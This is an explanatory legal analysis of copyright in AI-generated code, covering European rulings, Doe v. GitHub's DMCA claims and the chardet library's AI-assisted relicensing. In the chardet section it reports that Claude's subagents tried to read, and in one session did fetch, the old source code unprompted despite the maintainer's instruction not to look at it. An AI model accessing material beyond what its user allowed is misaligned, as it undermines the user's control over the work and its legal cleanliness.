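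A second Munich ruling is more useful for near-copies. In *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), GEMA sued the maker of a music generator over six songs. According to Conventus Law, Suno replied that its model contained only mathematical patterns and was too small to hold even 1% of the training data. It blamed any resemblance on GEMA, whose 338 prompts had included full lyrics. The court largely sided with GEMA, holding that a model memorises a work when it retains at least part of the work's content, not just general patterns, even if the stored version is inexact. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard detail. On that reasoning, a model that had retained Function A's statements but not its names could still contain a copy of it.

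A London judge had reached a different result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (November 2025). Getty accused Stability AI of using millions of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claims about training and outputs, partly because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, the court rejected this argument even on the assumption that the training had infringed copyright abroad. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, attributes the decision to the finding that Stable Diffusion did not "store or reproduce" Getty's images.

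The *Getty* finding concerned one image generator and the evidence about it, so a British court could reach a different conclusion about a language model that writes out a memorised function whenever someone asks for it. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that Getty was about to ask the Court of Appeal to find Stability AI liable. Getty had dropped its claim about outputs, so even a win wouldn't settle whether a particular output infringes.

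Scholars disagree about the right rule. Okoń reports that most agree with the Munich court, but a minority thinks memorisation isn't reproduction. The IPKat post proposes that a copy exists only when someone can perceive it through normal use of the medium. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that American law will treat a model as containing a copy only if the work is easy to extract. That rule could explain both European results, though neither court framed its decision that way. It would also mean that a model could contain copies of some functions and not others, which seems right given how few functions models reproduce closely.

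What the model contains matters less in a dispute with the stranger who published the AI version, because it doesn't change whether his program contains a copy of Function A. The Munich rulings mainly mean that authors could also sue the developer over the model, even if no user had published the output.

### Like Company v. Google

*Like Company v. Google* is the first generative AI case before the Court of Justice of the European Union. A Hungarian publisher complains that Google's chatbot Gemini used articles from its news sites for training and in answers to users. The Hungarian court referred its questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025. The Court's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the chatbot's text as "partially identical" to the publisher's. The Grand Chamber of fifteen judges heard the case on 10 March 2026, according to Hengeler Mueller (2026),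 the firm representing Google.

On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, recommended how it should rule. His advice isn't binding, but Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EuGH-Gutachten* that the Court often follows such advice and hasn't set a date for its judgment. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation.

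Szpunar concentrated on chatbots that fetch an article and use it to write an answer. According to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release about his opinion, the chatbot is allowed to relate the facts in the article. But the answer may infringe if it recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point where the reader no longer needs the original. Getting past a paywall or another technical barrier to fetch the article may also infringe. He would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures against them.

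A coding agent that finds Function A in a repository and returns it with new names does something quite similar. The statements remain recognisable, and anyone who has the AI version doesn't need the original. But the case concerns a special right for press publishers, not copyright in programs, and news articles leave far more room for expression than code does. The Court could also decide it on narrow grounds. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, urged the judges to be cautious because the reference was unclear about the facts and the consequences could be far-reaching.

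### Permission to train doesn't cover the output

Developers rely on the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining when they train models. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) quotes the legal definition of such mining as automated analysis of text and data "in order to generate information", such as patterns, trends and correlations. In Szpunar's view, the exception generally covers training. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar attaches two conditions: the developer must have lawful access to the material, which rules out pirate sites, and must respect any machine-readable opt-out by the owner.

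The exception applies to programs as well as prose, but it allows reproductions "for the purposes of text and data mining", which doesn't by itself permit an output that contains someone's code. An assistant that gives the stranger a renamed Function A is giving him the function itself, rather than information about it such as how often programmers test for minutes before hours. Similarly, a researcher who may photocopy newspapers to count the words in them can't hand out the photocopies.

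For programs, the mining exception also covers only the owner's rights over reproduction and alteration, not distribution, so it can't authorise anyone to distribute the result. Verfassungsblog (2025), like the American rulings on training, treats the output as a separate issue from training. An author who didn't opt out of mining therefore hasn't given up the right to object to copies in the output. Britain's exception is narrower and covers only non-commercial research.

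### Function A in Munich and London

Suppose the session log shows that the assistant opened Function A and wrote out the renamed version. Renaming the identifiers wouldn't give the stranger a defence in either city, because the copyright owner also controls alterations. His best defence would again be that thirteen lines of plain code contain nothing original.

The cap and the pointless conversion are weak on their own here too, and *SAS* makes it easier to treat the cap as functionality. The author would do better to rely on the whole arrangement, which fits *Infopaq*'s wording about choice, sequence and combination. A London judge should consider the copied features together. In *Designers Guild v. Russell Williams* (2000), a case about a fabric design, the House of Lords criticised the lower court for analysing the similarities one by one. Germany's highest civil court presumes that a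 complex program is original, but thirteen lines probably aren't complex enough for that presumption to apply.

So the first obstacle is about as hard to overcome as in the United States, and the claim could fail in either place. If the author overcomes it, the European result could still differ. It would matter less that Function A came from a library of fifty thousand lines, because the *Infopaq* test applies to the extract itself, not its share of the whole. The court also wouldn't require a closer match just because the function left little room for creativity. This would matter if the model had changed a few statements as well as the names, but not if it had only changed the names.

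The third and probably most important difference is that an American defendant who has taken protected expression can still argue fair use, whereas EU law has a closed list of exceptions. Those for programs let a lawful user make a back-up copy, study how the program works or, under strict conditions, decompile it so that other software can work with it. British law adds fair dealing, but only for particular purposes such as criticism, quotation and private study. None of these exceptions covers selling a product that contains somebody else's function.

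## Missing author and licence notices: Doe v. GitHub

The best-known American lawsuit over an AI coding assistant, *Doe v. GitHub*, is about missing notices, not infringement. A group of programmers complained that Copilot reproduced their code without their names and licence terms. They relied mainly on section 1202 of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) to stop people from stripping such information from copyrighted works. The programmers lost their appeal on that claim on 16 September 2026, but the ruling was much narrower than a finding that AI output isn't a copy.

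### The lawsuit and its examples

In November 2022, the programmers anonymously sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI in a California federal court. Their first complaint used short textbook functions as examples. Given the opening line of the `isEven` function, OpenAI's Codex model completed it with a solution to an exercise in the book *Eloquent JavaScript*. The output included a test line that the book's author had marked with question marks and left for readers to work out. The question marks are good evidence of copying, for the same reason as the cap in Function A.

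But the plaintiffs hadn't written that book. In May 2023, Judge Jon Tigar ruled that they couldn't seek damages without showing that Copilot had reproduced their own code. He also dismissed many of their claims. *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, a case summary by the research project Knowing Machines, lists fraud and false designation of origin among the dismissed claims.

The programmers then added examples of Copilot output that matched their own code except for differences they called cosmetic. The defendants objected that the programmers had obtained this output by prompting Copilot with their own code. Tigar still accepted the examples as enough for three of the five plaintiffs to seek damages.

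By then the complaint contained eight claims: one under the DMCA, two for breach of contract, and five under state law on matters such as negligence and unfair competition (Northern District of California, *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc*, 2024). Tigar dismissed state-law claims because federal copyright law overrides claims that protect essentially the same rights (Sookman, 2024). Only the DMCA claim and the two contract claims were left when the case reached the Ninth Circuit.

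None of these was a claim for copyright infringement, so the programmers haven't had to prove that Copilot took protected expression, and the defendants haven't had to prove fair use. The DMCA was also attractive because, in most courts, authors can sue under section 1202 without registering their copyrights, and they can ask for $2,500 to $25,000 per violation without proving a financial loss. The original complaint assumed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one unlawful output and that each output violated section 1202 three times. At the minimum of $2,500 per violation, that comes to $9 billion.

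### What section 1202(b) forbids

Copyright management information (CMI) includes a work's title, the names of its author and copyright owner, and the terms for using it, when conveyed in connection with copies of the work. The author's name and the words "MIT License" in a comment at the top of a file plainly qualify. A separate licence file in the same repository probably qualifies too.

In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit suggested that a web address could also be CMI, according to Tushnet (2026) in *5th Circuit puts its own spin on the server test*. The court recognised that it might be hard to prove that someone removed an address intentionally. This could matter for code because programmers often credit a borrowed function with only a link.

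To win under section 1202(b)(1), a claimant has to show that the defendant:

1. removed or altered CMI
2. did so intentionally
3. had no authority from the copyright owner or the law
4. knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that this would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal an infringement.

Section 1202(b)(3) covers people who distribute a work after someone has removed its CMI. They are liable only if they know the CMI was removed without authorisation, and the fourth element also applies to them.

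If copyright protects Function A, a programmer who downloads it, deletes its author's name and sells it as his own could meet all four elements. The stranger who got the AI version from an assistant is in a much better position, because he didn't delete anything and can hardly know that CMI is missing from a function he has never seen.

The fourth element is often hard to prove. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers sued a company whose software stripped hidden data, including their names, from pictures of houses for sale. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them because they hadn't shown that the company knew, or had reason to know, that removing the data would probably lead to infringement, and a mere possibility wasn't enough.

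In a *Stanford Law Review* note, Bersh (2026) argues that courts have applied the section's intent requirement too lightly for it to limit claims against language models. *Stevens* suggests that the knowledge requirement, at least, still has some force in the Ninth Circuit.

This element also ties the claim to infringement, although the two are supposed to be separate. If copyright protects nothing in Function B, copying it is not infringement, so someone who deletes its header has no infringement to conceal, even if his reasons are dishonest.

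Section 1202(a) separately prohibits false copyright management information (CMI), so someone who puts his own copyright notice on the AI version might violate it. But he is liable only if he knows the notice is false and intends it to help or hide an infringement. That is hard to prove if he sincerely believes the assistant wrote something new.

### Judge Tigar's identicality rulings

The programmers' DMCA claim depended on whether leaving out a notice counts as removing it. When a model writes out a function without its header, nobody has deleted the header from an existing file. The programmers argued that the result was the same for them, since somebody now had their code without their names.

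In January 2024, Tigar dismissed the claim because the programmers hadn't shown identical copies, but he allowed them to try again. He applied the "identicality requirement", which *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (Sinatra, 2024) defines as a rule that the work with missing copyright management information (CMI) must be identical to the original. The programmers had called the differences in their examples cosmetic, which conceded that there were differences.

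The plaintiffs amended the complaint to say that Copilot sometimes produced "identical copies of code Copilot was trained on" and would do so more often as the model grew, and they cited a study of memorisation. Tigar noted that, according to the study, Copilot rarely output memorised code in ordinary use, and mostly did so when given long excerpts that closely resembled its training data. He dismissed the DMCA claim for good on 24 June 2024.

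Under a strict identicality requirement, the author of Function A has no claim over the AI version because the names are different. That would be true even if the stranger had downloaded the original file, deleted the header and changed the names himself. It seems unlikely that Congress meant to let someone avoid liability by renaming a variable.

Under the opposite rule, every similar work without the author's notice would count as a work from which someone had removed CMI. Almost any infringement of a work that carried a notice would then also violate section 1202, and some copying that copyright law allows might violate it too.

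### Other courts on identicality

Other district judges had disagreed about this before *Doe*, mostly in cases that didn't involve AI. In *Frost-Tsuji Architects v. Highway Inn* (2015), an architecture firm complained that the architects who replaced it had based their plans on its drawings and left out its name. A judge in Hawaii held that making new drawings didn't amount to removing the firm's CMI. In *Kirk Kara v. Western Stone* (2020), a California judge rejected a jewellery designer's claim because the retailer's rings, though perhaps substantially similar, weren't identical copies.

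In *ADR International v. Institute for Supply Management* (2023), by contrast, a Texas judge refused to add a requirement that copies be identical, because the statute doesn't contain one. *Beijing Meishe v. TikTok* (2024) was closer to *Doe*, since it concerned source code for editing video. Another judge in Tigar's district declined to dismiss that claim for lack of an identical copy, a month after Tigar dismissed the programmers' claim in *Doe*.

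These cases are easier to reconcile by asking whether someone removed the notice from an actual copy. An architect who draws a new plan leaves the author's name on the old one, but a company that edits a copied source file may have deleted its notice, whatever else it changed. The identicality requirement distinguishes these situations only roughly, and it is least reliable for renamed copies.

Tigar recognised the disagreement and, on 27 September 2024, certified his ruling for an early appeal. The Ninth Circuit agreed on 19 December to hear the appeal, as Mealey's reported in *9th Circuit Accepts Appeal In GitHub DMCA AI Case* (2025).

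### The arguments on appeal

The programmers argued that the text, context and purpose of section 1202(b) don't support an identicality requirement, and that such a requirement would let someone who removed CMI escape liability by making one cosmetic change. According to Mealey's *Coders Push Back On DMCA Identicality Ruling In AI Case* (2025), they also argued that even if the section did require identical copies, the defendants had used exact copies of their code for training and had removed the CMI from those copies.

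STM, an association of academic publishers, supported the programmers in a joint brief, arguing that the identicality requirement conflicts with the statute and with copyright treaties the United States has signed. It was particularly worried about text, which is easy to alter. Code is at least as easy to alter, since a programmer can use a code editor to rename every variable in a file within seconds.

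When the defendants opposed the appeal in 2024, they defended a rule that the copy must be substantially identical. By July 2025 they were calling strict identicality a straw man. They argued that section 1202(b) requires someone to remove or alter the copyright management information (CMI) on an existing work, and that creating a new work without CMI isn't enough.

In their *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025), the programmers treated this as a concession on the only question before the court. They also denied asking for a general right to be credited.

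The defendants lost little by changing their position. Under the identicality requirement, they would have had trouble defending any output that reproduced a plaintiff's code exactly. Requiring actual removal gave them an argument that covered exact copies too.

The defendants' supporters focused on the consequences of the programmers' reading. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, warned that it would create "a freestanding right of attribution", a general right that American copyright law does not have. In a brief, the Chamber of Progress and CCIA (2025), two technology industry groups, called the potential result a "super-copyright".

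This concern also applies outside AI. A critic may quote a paragraph from a novel without reproducing the copyright page, and fair use usually protects her. If omitting a notice always counted as removing it, she would still face a claim. She would have a defence under the fourth element, because a fair use doesn't infringe, but she might have to establish it in an expensive lawsuit.

The judges heard the case on 11 February 2026. According to Courthouse News, Judge Eric Miller told the programmers' lawyer that the programmers needed to show a "nonspeculative, realistic possibility" that Copilot would reproduce their content without attribution.

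### What the Ninth Circuit decided

The programmers won on standing, the point Miller had raised at the hearing. He wrote the Ninth Circuit's opinion, which held that they had a real enough stake to bring the claim because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury.

The programmers lost on the claim itself. In the court's view, their allegations showed that Copilot and Codex create new works that never contained copyright management information (CMI), rather than removing or altering CMI from a copy of an existing work. The court refused to consider whether the defendants had removed CMI during training, because the programmers had forfeited that argument. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, they hadn't given enough notice that they wanted to pursue it.

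The appeal was about the identicality requirement, but the court didn't need it to reach this result. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) quotes the main passage, which requires plaintiffs to allege facts showing that the defendants removed or altered CMI on existing copies, not just that "a similar or derivative work does not include the CMI". CCIA also reports two limits on the ruling. Being merely similar to the original doesn't automatically exempt a work from section 1202, and the similarity can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed CMI.

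CCIA was on the winning side and had no obvious reason to emphasize those limits. So the Ninth Circuit seems to have replaced the strict identicality requirement with a test of what happened to the notice. An exact match isn't necessary if there is other evidence of removal, nor is it sufficient, since the programmers alleged identical copies and still lost.

The table below compares the two rules for Function A, assuming that the author's file has a header with a name and licence, that copyright protects the function, and that the claimant can prove intent and knowledge.

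| What happened | Strict identicality requirement | Ninth Circuit's 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| A person deletes the header and changes nothing else | Violation | Violation |
| A person deletes the header and renames the variables | No violation | Violation |
| A model writes the function from memory, word for word, without the header | Possible violation | No violation without other evidence of removal |
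| A model writes the function from memory, with new names and without the header | No violation | No violation without other evidence of removal |
| An agent opens the file and writes a renamed version without the header | No violation | Unclear |

Renaming identifiers could decide the case under Tigar's rule, but it matters much less under the Ninth Circuit's test. Under that test, renaming doesn't protect a person who deleted a header, and a model's output isn't a violation just because it keeps the original names.

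Similarity will probably be better evidence that a person removed a notice than that a model did. If a programmer's 2,000-line file matches somebody else's down to the spelling mistakes, and only the header is missing, the obvious explanation is that he had the file and deleted the header. A model could instead have memorised the code and started its output below the header.

An author might have a stronger claim with evidence that the developer had trained the model to leave notices out. According to Courthouse News, the programmers' lawyer made a similar accusation at the hearing, saying that the defendants had trained their programs "to ignore or remove the CMI" (copyright management information).

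### Agents that open the original file

The last case in the table is the hardest, and it is increasingly common. Suppose a coding agent opens Function A's file, reads the header and the function, and writes the AI version into the user's project. The agent's working text at one point contained a complete copy with the author's name, but the user ends up with the function without the name.

The author could argue that the agent removed his notice. He has an existing copy, a log of the agent reading it, and a close match without the notice. The programmers had none of this in their examples, where Copilot worked from what it had learned in training. *Murphy v. Millennium Radio Group* (2011) might also help him. A radio station scanned a photograph from a magazine and posted it without the photographer's credit, which was printed beside the picture. The Third Circuit let the photographer pursue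 a claim under section 1202, even though the station could say it had only left out part of the page.

The developer or the user would reply that the agent left the original file untouched and wrote a new one. The same is true of a person who copies everything below a file's header into another program. If that counts as removal, it is hard to see why the agent's version shouldn't, except that the agent also changed the names. If it doesn't count, anyone can avoid section 1202 by copying the code without the header instead of copying both and then deleting the header.

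The author would still have to prove intent. A user who told the agent to find a parser and remove the credits faces serious legal risk, while one who only asked for a parser and never saw the file probably does not.

The user can also create a problem. Models sometimes reproduce a licence header along with the code. A user who deletes the header because it looks untidy has read the author's name and removed CMI from a copy that contained it.

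### Why "new works" doesn't settle infringement

Someone accused of publishing a renamed copy might quote the Ninth Circuit's statement that Copilot creates new works. They could then argue that the AI version of Function A is a new work, so it can't be a copy of the old one.

This interpretation gives too much weight to the word "new". A French translation of an English novel is a new work in the same sense, and it infringes if the translator has no permission. The court referred to a "similar or derivative work" without CMI, and a derivative work needs the owner's permission.

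Because the defendants had asked for dismissal before any trial, the court had to accept the programmers' factual allegations, including examples in which Copilot reproduced "essentially verbatim" copies of their code. If such output can still be a new work for section 1202, calling it a new work can't mean that it is original or that the model created it independently.

Function A's author could therefore lose under section 1202 and still win an infringement claim, if thirteen lines contain enough protected expression. EFF noted that the *Doe* plaintiffs had chosen not to argue that the new code infringed. CCIA also accepts that AI-generated code can still lead to liability despite the ruling.

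A company can also violate section 1202 before any infringement has happened. For example, a company that plans to infringe later may violate it by deleting the headers from a library to hide from its customers that the code is under the GPL.

### Notices removed before training

The Ninth Circuit treated the training argument as forfeited and so did not decide it, though it could matter more to AI developers than the question the court answered. A developer that deletes header comments from its copies of source files before training has literally removed CMI from existing copies. The claim is much weaker if the developer leaves the headers in and the model doesn't repeat them.

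Courts in New York have considered similar claims from news publishers. In *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024), two news sites alleged that OpenAI had stripped authors' names and copyright notices from their articles before training ChatGPT. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case for lack of standing. The sites hadn't shown any concrete harm from edited articles in a private training set, and she thought it unlikely that ChatGPT would reproduce one of their articles. She suspected the sites were really objecting to OpenAI using their work without paying.

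*Doe* and *Raw Story* reach opposite results on standing, but on different facts. The programmers in *Doe* had examples of Copilot reproducing their own code, while the news sites in *Raw Story* had no examples of their articles in ChatGPT's output. An author who can show even one close match is therefore more likely to establish standing, though the Ninth Circuit's ruling shows that the match may not help much beyond that.

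Other New York judges have let claims over removed CMI proceed, without deciding whether OpenAI broke the law. Judge Jed Rakoff let the news site The Intercept pursue a claim that OpenAI had removed CMI from the site's articles for training. According to Sookman, Judge Sidney Stein confirmed in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* in December 2025 that claims of intentional removal can survive an early attempt to dismiss them.

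A developer with a good fair use defence can also use it to answer a claim over removed CMI. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the Northern District of California rejected a claim that Meta had removed CMI from authors' books before training on them. The judge had already found the training to be fair use, so the removal could not have helped or hidden an infringement.

A court can't use that reasoning if it finds the training unlawful, as the Third Circuit did in the case about Westlaw's headnotes. The reasoning might also fail for code if the code's author shows that the developer knew its model would give users recognisable copies without showing them the licence. The infringement would then be in the output, which needs its own fair use defence.

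Bersh proposes limiting claims against language models to outputs that exactly match the training data, because the removal of the notices is both clear and technically avoidable only in those cases. This rule would be simple to apply, but it would exclude every renamed copy and encourage developers to make their models change code slightly. The Ninth Circuit's test avoids that incentive, but it gives programmers almost no protection against a model that reproduces their code exactly from memory without naming them.

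### After the ruling

In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomed the decision on EFF's behalf as a win for internet users and programmers. It is a win for programmers who use Copilot or write code that happens to resemble someone else's, but less obviously for those who publish code and ask only for credit.

PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the decision one day after it was issued, in a California lawsuit by music publishers who also have a DMCA claim. The judge had scheduled a hearing for 21 October on both sides' requests for judgment. Unlike the programmers in *Doe*, the publishers also claim infringement, saying that Anthropic copied 499 song lyrics both in training and in the output of its model Claude. Programmers could learn more about their own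 position from a ruling on the output than from *Doe*, although lyrics are easier to protect than code.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling binds federal trial courts in California and eight other western states, but judges in New York or Texas can disagree with it. The programmers have until at least 15 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The appeal didn't cover their two contract claims. For most open-source authors, those claims raise the more direct question of whether a company breaks the licence when it reproduces code without the required notices.

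## Rewriting a licensed program with AI to change its licence

Some people want a particular program but dislike its licence, so they have an AI rewrite it and release the result on freer terms. If the new version contains none of the original's protected expression, the old licence doesn't apply to it. If some remains, only the copyright owners can change the terms for that part. Contributors usually keep the copyright in what they wrote, so an old open-source project may have hundreds of owners, some of whom will be impossible to find.

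### From renaming to a new design

Suppose Function A is under the GPL and a company wants to use it in a closed product. It could ask an AI for any of these rewrites:

| Rewrite | What stays the same | Effect on protected expression |
|---|---|---|
| New identifiers | Every statement, in the same order | Removes the names at most |
| Restructuring | The method and some of the statements | Removes some, depending on the edits |
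| Translation into another language | The order of the steps and most details | Removes the wording but may leave the arrangement |
| New design | The task | Removes all of it, unless details carry over |

Translation removes less than it seems to. Here is an invented JavaScript version of Function A:

```javascript
function toSeconds(spec) {
  let acc = 0, buf = "";
  for (const c of spec) {
    if (c === "m") { acc = acc + 60 * parseInt(buf); buf = ""; }
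    else if (c === "s") { acc = acc + parseInt(buf); buf = ""; }
    else if (c === "h") { acc = acc + 3600 * parseInt(buf); buf = ""; }
    else { buf = buf + c; }
  }
  acc = Math.trunc(acc);
  return Math.min(acc, 90061);
}
```

JPlag can't score this pair because it only compares programs written in the same language. But the odd order of the tests, the cap and the pointless conversion to a whole number all remain. The US Copyright Act lists translations among derivative works, and the defendants in *Whelan* and *Atari* lost even though they had switched programming languages.

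Restructured code is the hardest to judge. If the model moves the three units into a table and drops the pointless line, the result looks much like the independent version, apart from the cap. A large program may also mix several kinds of rewriting, such as a newly designed engine and a helper file with only the names changed. The helper file could infringe by itself, as the nine lines of `rangeCheck` did.

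### How a clean-room rewrite works

Companies that wanted to imitate a competitor's software faced this problem long before AI. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, gives the most famous example, Compaq's 1982 clone of the IBM BIOS, the built-in software that starts a PC. Compaq used two teams. The method usually goes like this:

1. The first team studies the original and writes a specification of what it does.
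2. A reviewer, often a lawyer, removes any code from the specification, along with anything else that describes how the original is written.
3. The second team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from the specification.
4. Both teams keep records, and any questions between them go through the reviewer in writing.

The second team can't copy code it has never seen, and the specification should give it only ideas and functions, which copyright doesn't protect. If parts of the two programs still match, the records help show that the match is a coincidence or that the task required it.

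*NEC v. Intel* (1989) used a clean room differently. NEC made processors compatible with Intel's, and Intel claimed that NEC had copied its microcode, the instructions inside a chip that tell its circuits how to carry out each command. NEC's engineer had studied Intel's microcode, so NEC couldn't deny access. For the lawsuit, NEC had another engineer write microcode from specifications without seeing Intel's. His version resembled Intel's too. The judge found this compelling evidence that the hardware and the need for compatibility had caused the similarities, and ruled that NEC hadn't infringed. (He also held that Intel had lost its copyright by letting chips go out without notices.)

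NEC used a clean room as a control experiment rather than to make its product, and it still won. This shows that a clean room is a way to produce evidence, not a legal requirement. *Sony v. Connectix* (2000) supports this conclusion. Connectix's engineers repeatedly copied Sony's PlayStation BIOS while writing a program that ran PlayStation games on a computer. The Ninth Circuit held that this was fair use because they needed the copies to study how the BIOS worked and the finished product contained none of Sony's code.

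### The chardet dispute

Chardet is a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding, the system that assigns numbers to letters. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the Lesser GPL (LGPL), which lets closed-source programs use a library but requires modified versions of the library to stay under the LGPL. Chardet was a translation of C++ code by Mozilla and took its licence from that code. Pilgrim left the public internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained the library since 2012. According to Blanchard, people download it more than 130 million times a month.

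The licence kept chardet out of Python's standard library, the modules that come with every installation. In *The relicensing of chardet*, Corbet (2026) quotes a 2021 comment in which Blanchard said he would change the licence if he could.

In February 2026 Blanchard had Claude write a replacement. He started with an empty repository and a list of requirements, which included keeping the same name and public functions and using no GPL or LGPL code. He also told Claude not to look at the existing program. The rewrite took five days, and by his measurements the new version was 41 times faster than the previous one.

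chardet's *Changelog* (2026) dates version 7.0.0 to 2 March, while Willison, writing on 5 March, put the release "two days ago". The project's own date is the better one to use, and a difference in time zones could explain the gap. The current changelog also describes 7.0.0 as 0BSD-licensed, although it came out under MIT. Blanchard switched to 0BSD, which doesn't even require attribution, with version 7.3.0 on 24 March and applied the change to every earlier 7.x release.

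Pilgrim reappeared on 4 March and objected on the project's GitHub page. He argued that the maintainers had no right to relicense the project, because modified LGPL code must stay under the LGPL. He considered their claim of a complete rewrite irrelevant, since they had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code".

Blanchard admitted he had no separation between people who knew the old code and people who wrote the new code. But he called clean-room methods "a means to an end, not the end itself", and said he could show by measurement that the new code was independent.

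Richard Fontana, who helped write the GPL and LGPL version 3, saw no basis for requiring chardet 7.0.0 to use the LGPL. In a comment that Willison quoted on 27 March, he said that nobody had identified copyrightable material from earlier versions in 7.0.0, as far as he knew. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the licensing lawyer Heather Meeker says this is probably right as a matter of copyright.

The blog The Build argues that using Claude didn't give Blanchard the right to relicense the code. Bradley Kuhn, posting as bkuhn, said he was leading a study of the case at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends open-source licences. He advised commercial users of chardet to call their lawyers in the meantime. A packager for the Linux distribution Fedora said Fedora could stay on chardet 6.0.0 for quite a while.

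### What a 1.3% similarity score shows

Blanchard's main evidence was a JPlag comparison of version 7.0.0 with version 6.0.0, the last release under the LGPL. He first reported a maximum similarity of 1.29%, and later 1.30%. JPlag's maximum similarity is the percentage of the smaller program that matches the larger one, and version 7.0.0 was the smaller. JPlag found three matches totalling 47 tokens, which implies that version 7.0.0 has about 3,600 tokens. One match consisted of import statements, another set up command-line options, and the third paired a list of language codes with unrelated variables.

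The average similarity, which counts the tokens of both programs, was only 0.04%, but this figure is less useful because it can be low even when code is copied. In Blanchard's own table, versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 had an average similarity of 3.3% and a maximum of 80%. The detection code carried over unchanged, but the average was low because 6.0.0 was many times larger.

He also reported that `git blame`, a tool that names the last person to change each line, credited no lines of 7.0.0 to Pilgrim. This is limited evidence against copying, because anyone who renames a variable is then credited with that line. According to the changelog, Blanchard did this in 2017, replacing names like `mTypicalPositiveRatio` with `typical_positive_ratio`. The tool can also search for lines copied from other files, but it needs matching text, so it might have missed a thoroughly renamed copy of chardet.

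Renaming identifiers doesn't lower a JPlag score, so 1.3% is good evidence that Claude didn't copy whole files and change the names. It doesn't show that Claude wrote the program independently. In Moumoula and colleagues' tests, one agent with access to the original code produced a rewrite that scored 2%. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into the programming language Lisp would also score low, though most people would call it derived from the original.

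JPlag also ignores most of the material that Blanchard says is identical in both versions. This material is data, such as the plain quotation mark that replaces a curly one in encodings without curly quotes. Copyright probably doesn't cover these facts, but the low score can't show that.

The two programs' designs are better evidence. The old program ran dozens of "probers" in parallel, each of which tested the text for an encoding and kept a running confidence score. The new one runs twelve stages in sequence, each of which either gives an answer or shortens the list of candidates. For encodings that use several bytes per character, the old program followed hand-written tables one byte at a time, whereas the new one uses Python's own decoder.

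Blanchard adds that encoding detectors from Google, IBM and Firefox use much the same general techniques as chardet 7, which suggests that the techniques are standard. He chose these examples himself, and IBM's detector drew on the same Mozilla research as chardet. Even so, an infringement claim looks weak unless someone finds specific passages that carried over. The new design supports that conclusion much more strongly than the 1.3% figure does.

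### What Claude had read and remembered

Blanchard says chardet's source code was in Claude's training data, while Willison says only that this is very likely. Blanchard tested Claude's memory by asking it to describe the old program without looking anything up. Claude correctly explained how tables of byte types and states rule out encodings, but it omitted several probers and got the relationships between others wrong.

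Claude also referred to three states as `ME_ONE`, `ME_TWO` and `ME_THREE`. The states exist in the code only as numbers, so Claude had made up the names. Blanchard treats the errors as a sign that Claude couldn't reliably reproduce the source. But a model that remembers a structure and supplies its own names could produce a renamed copy. A flawed description also doesn't prove that the model would make the same mistakes when writing code.

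Claude also read some of the old code during the rewrite. On the first day, one of its subagents (helper agents that work on part of a task) tried twice to look through Blanchard's copy of the old project, and he blocked it both times. His summary says that subagents read old source in three sessions, but his detailed log lists five sessions in which Claude or its subagents did:

| Date | Old files | Why Claude read them | What it used |
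|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February (two sessions) | `charsets.py` | Blanchard asked it to | The era to which each encoding belongs |
| 25 February | `create_language_model.py`, `languages.py` | Blanchard asked it to | Character substitutions and the encodings for each language |
| 26 February | `__init__.py` | To compare the speed of old and new versions | Names and types of function inputs |
| 27 February | `universaldetector.py`, `__init__.py` | Subagents fetched them unprompted | Default settings and a table of encoding names |

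The last session is the most serious because Claude had all of `universaldetector.py`, about 567 lines, in its context while it wrote code. The session was for making old settings work in the new version. Blanchard concedes that he had wanted to avoid this kind of exposure, but he had saved the new detection engine two days earlier, so reading the file in this session couldn't have influenced the engine.

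Blanchard also argues that he wrote nearly all the code in these files and can license his own work however he likes. Contributors to an LGPL project normally keep that right. But he relies on `git blame`, which credits him with 510 of the 567 lines and only shows who last changed each line. If some of his lines are edited versions of Pilgrim's or Mozilla's, he can't relicense what he took from them.

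None of this exposure is infringement by itself, since anyone may read LGPL code. Pilgrim's argument assumes that the new program is a modified version of the old one, which is the point in dispute. The exposure matters because if someone found a distinctive passage from the old code in the new program, Blanchard could hardly claim it was a coincidence.

### Keeping the functions, tests and name

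Chardet 7 keeps the old public functions so that existing programs still work. Google did roughly the same with Java, so *Google v. Oracle* would give Blanchard a good fair use argument even if copyright covered the functions' names. In Europe, *SAS* would at least let him reproduce what the library does.

The plan for the rewrite began with tests, so Claude could check its work against the results users expected. Matching those results doesn't by itself make a program infringing. But copying test files into the new repository is copying code, and those files keep their old licence. A test that checks the exact wording of an error message also forces the new program to repeat that wording.

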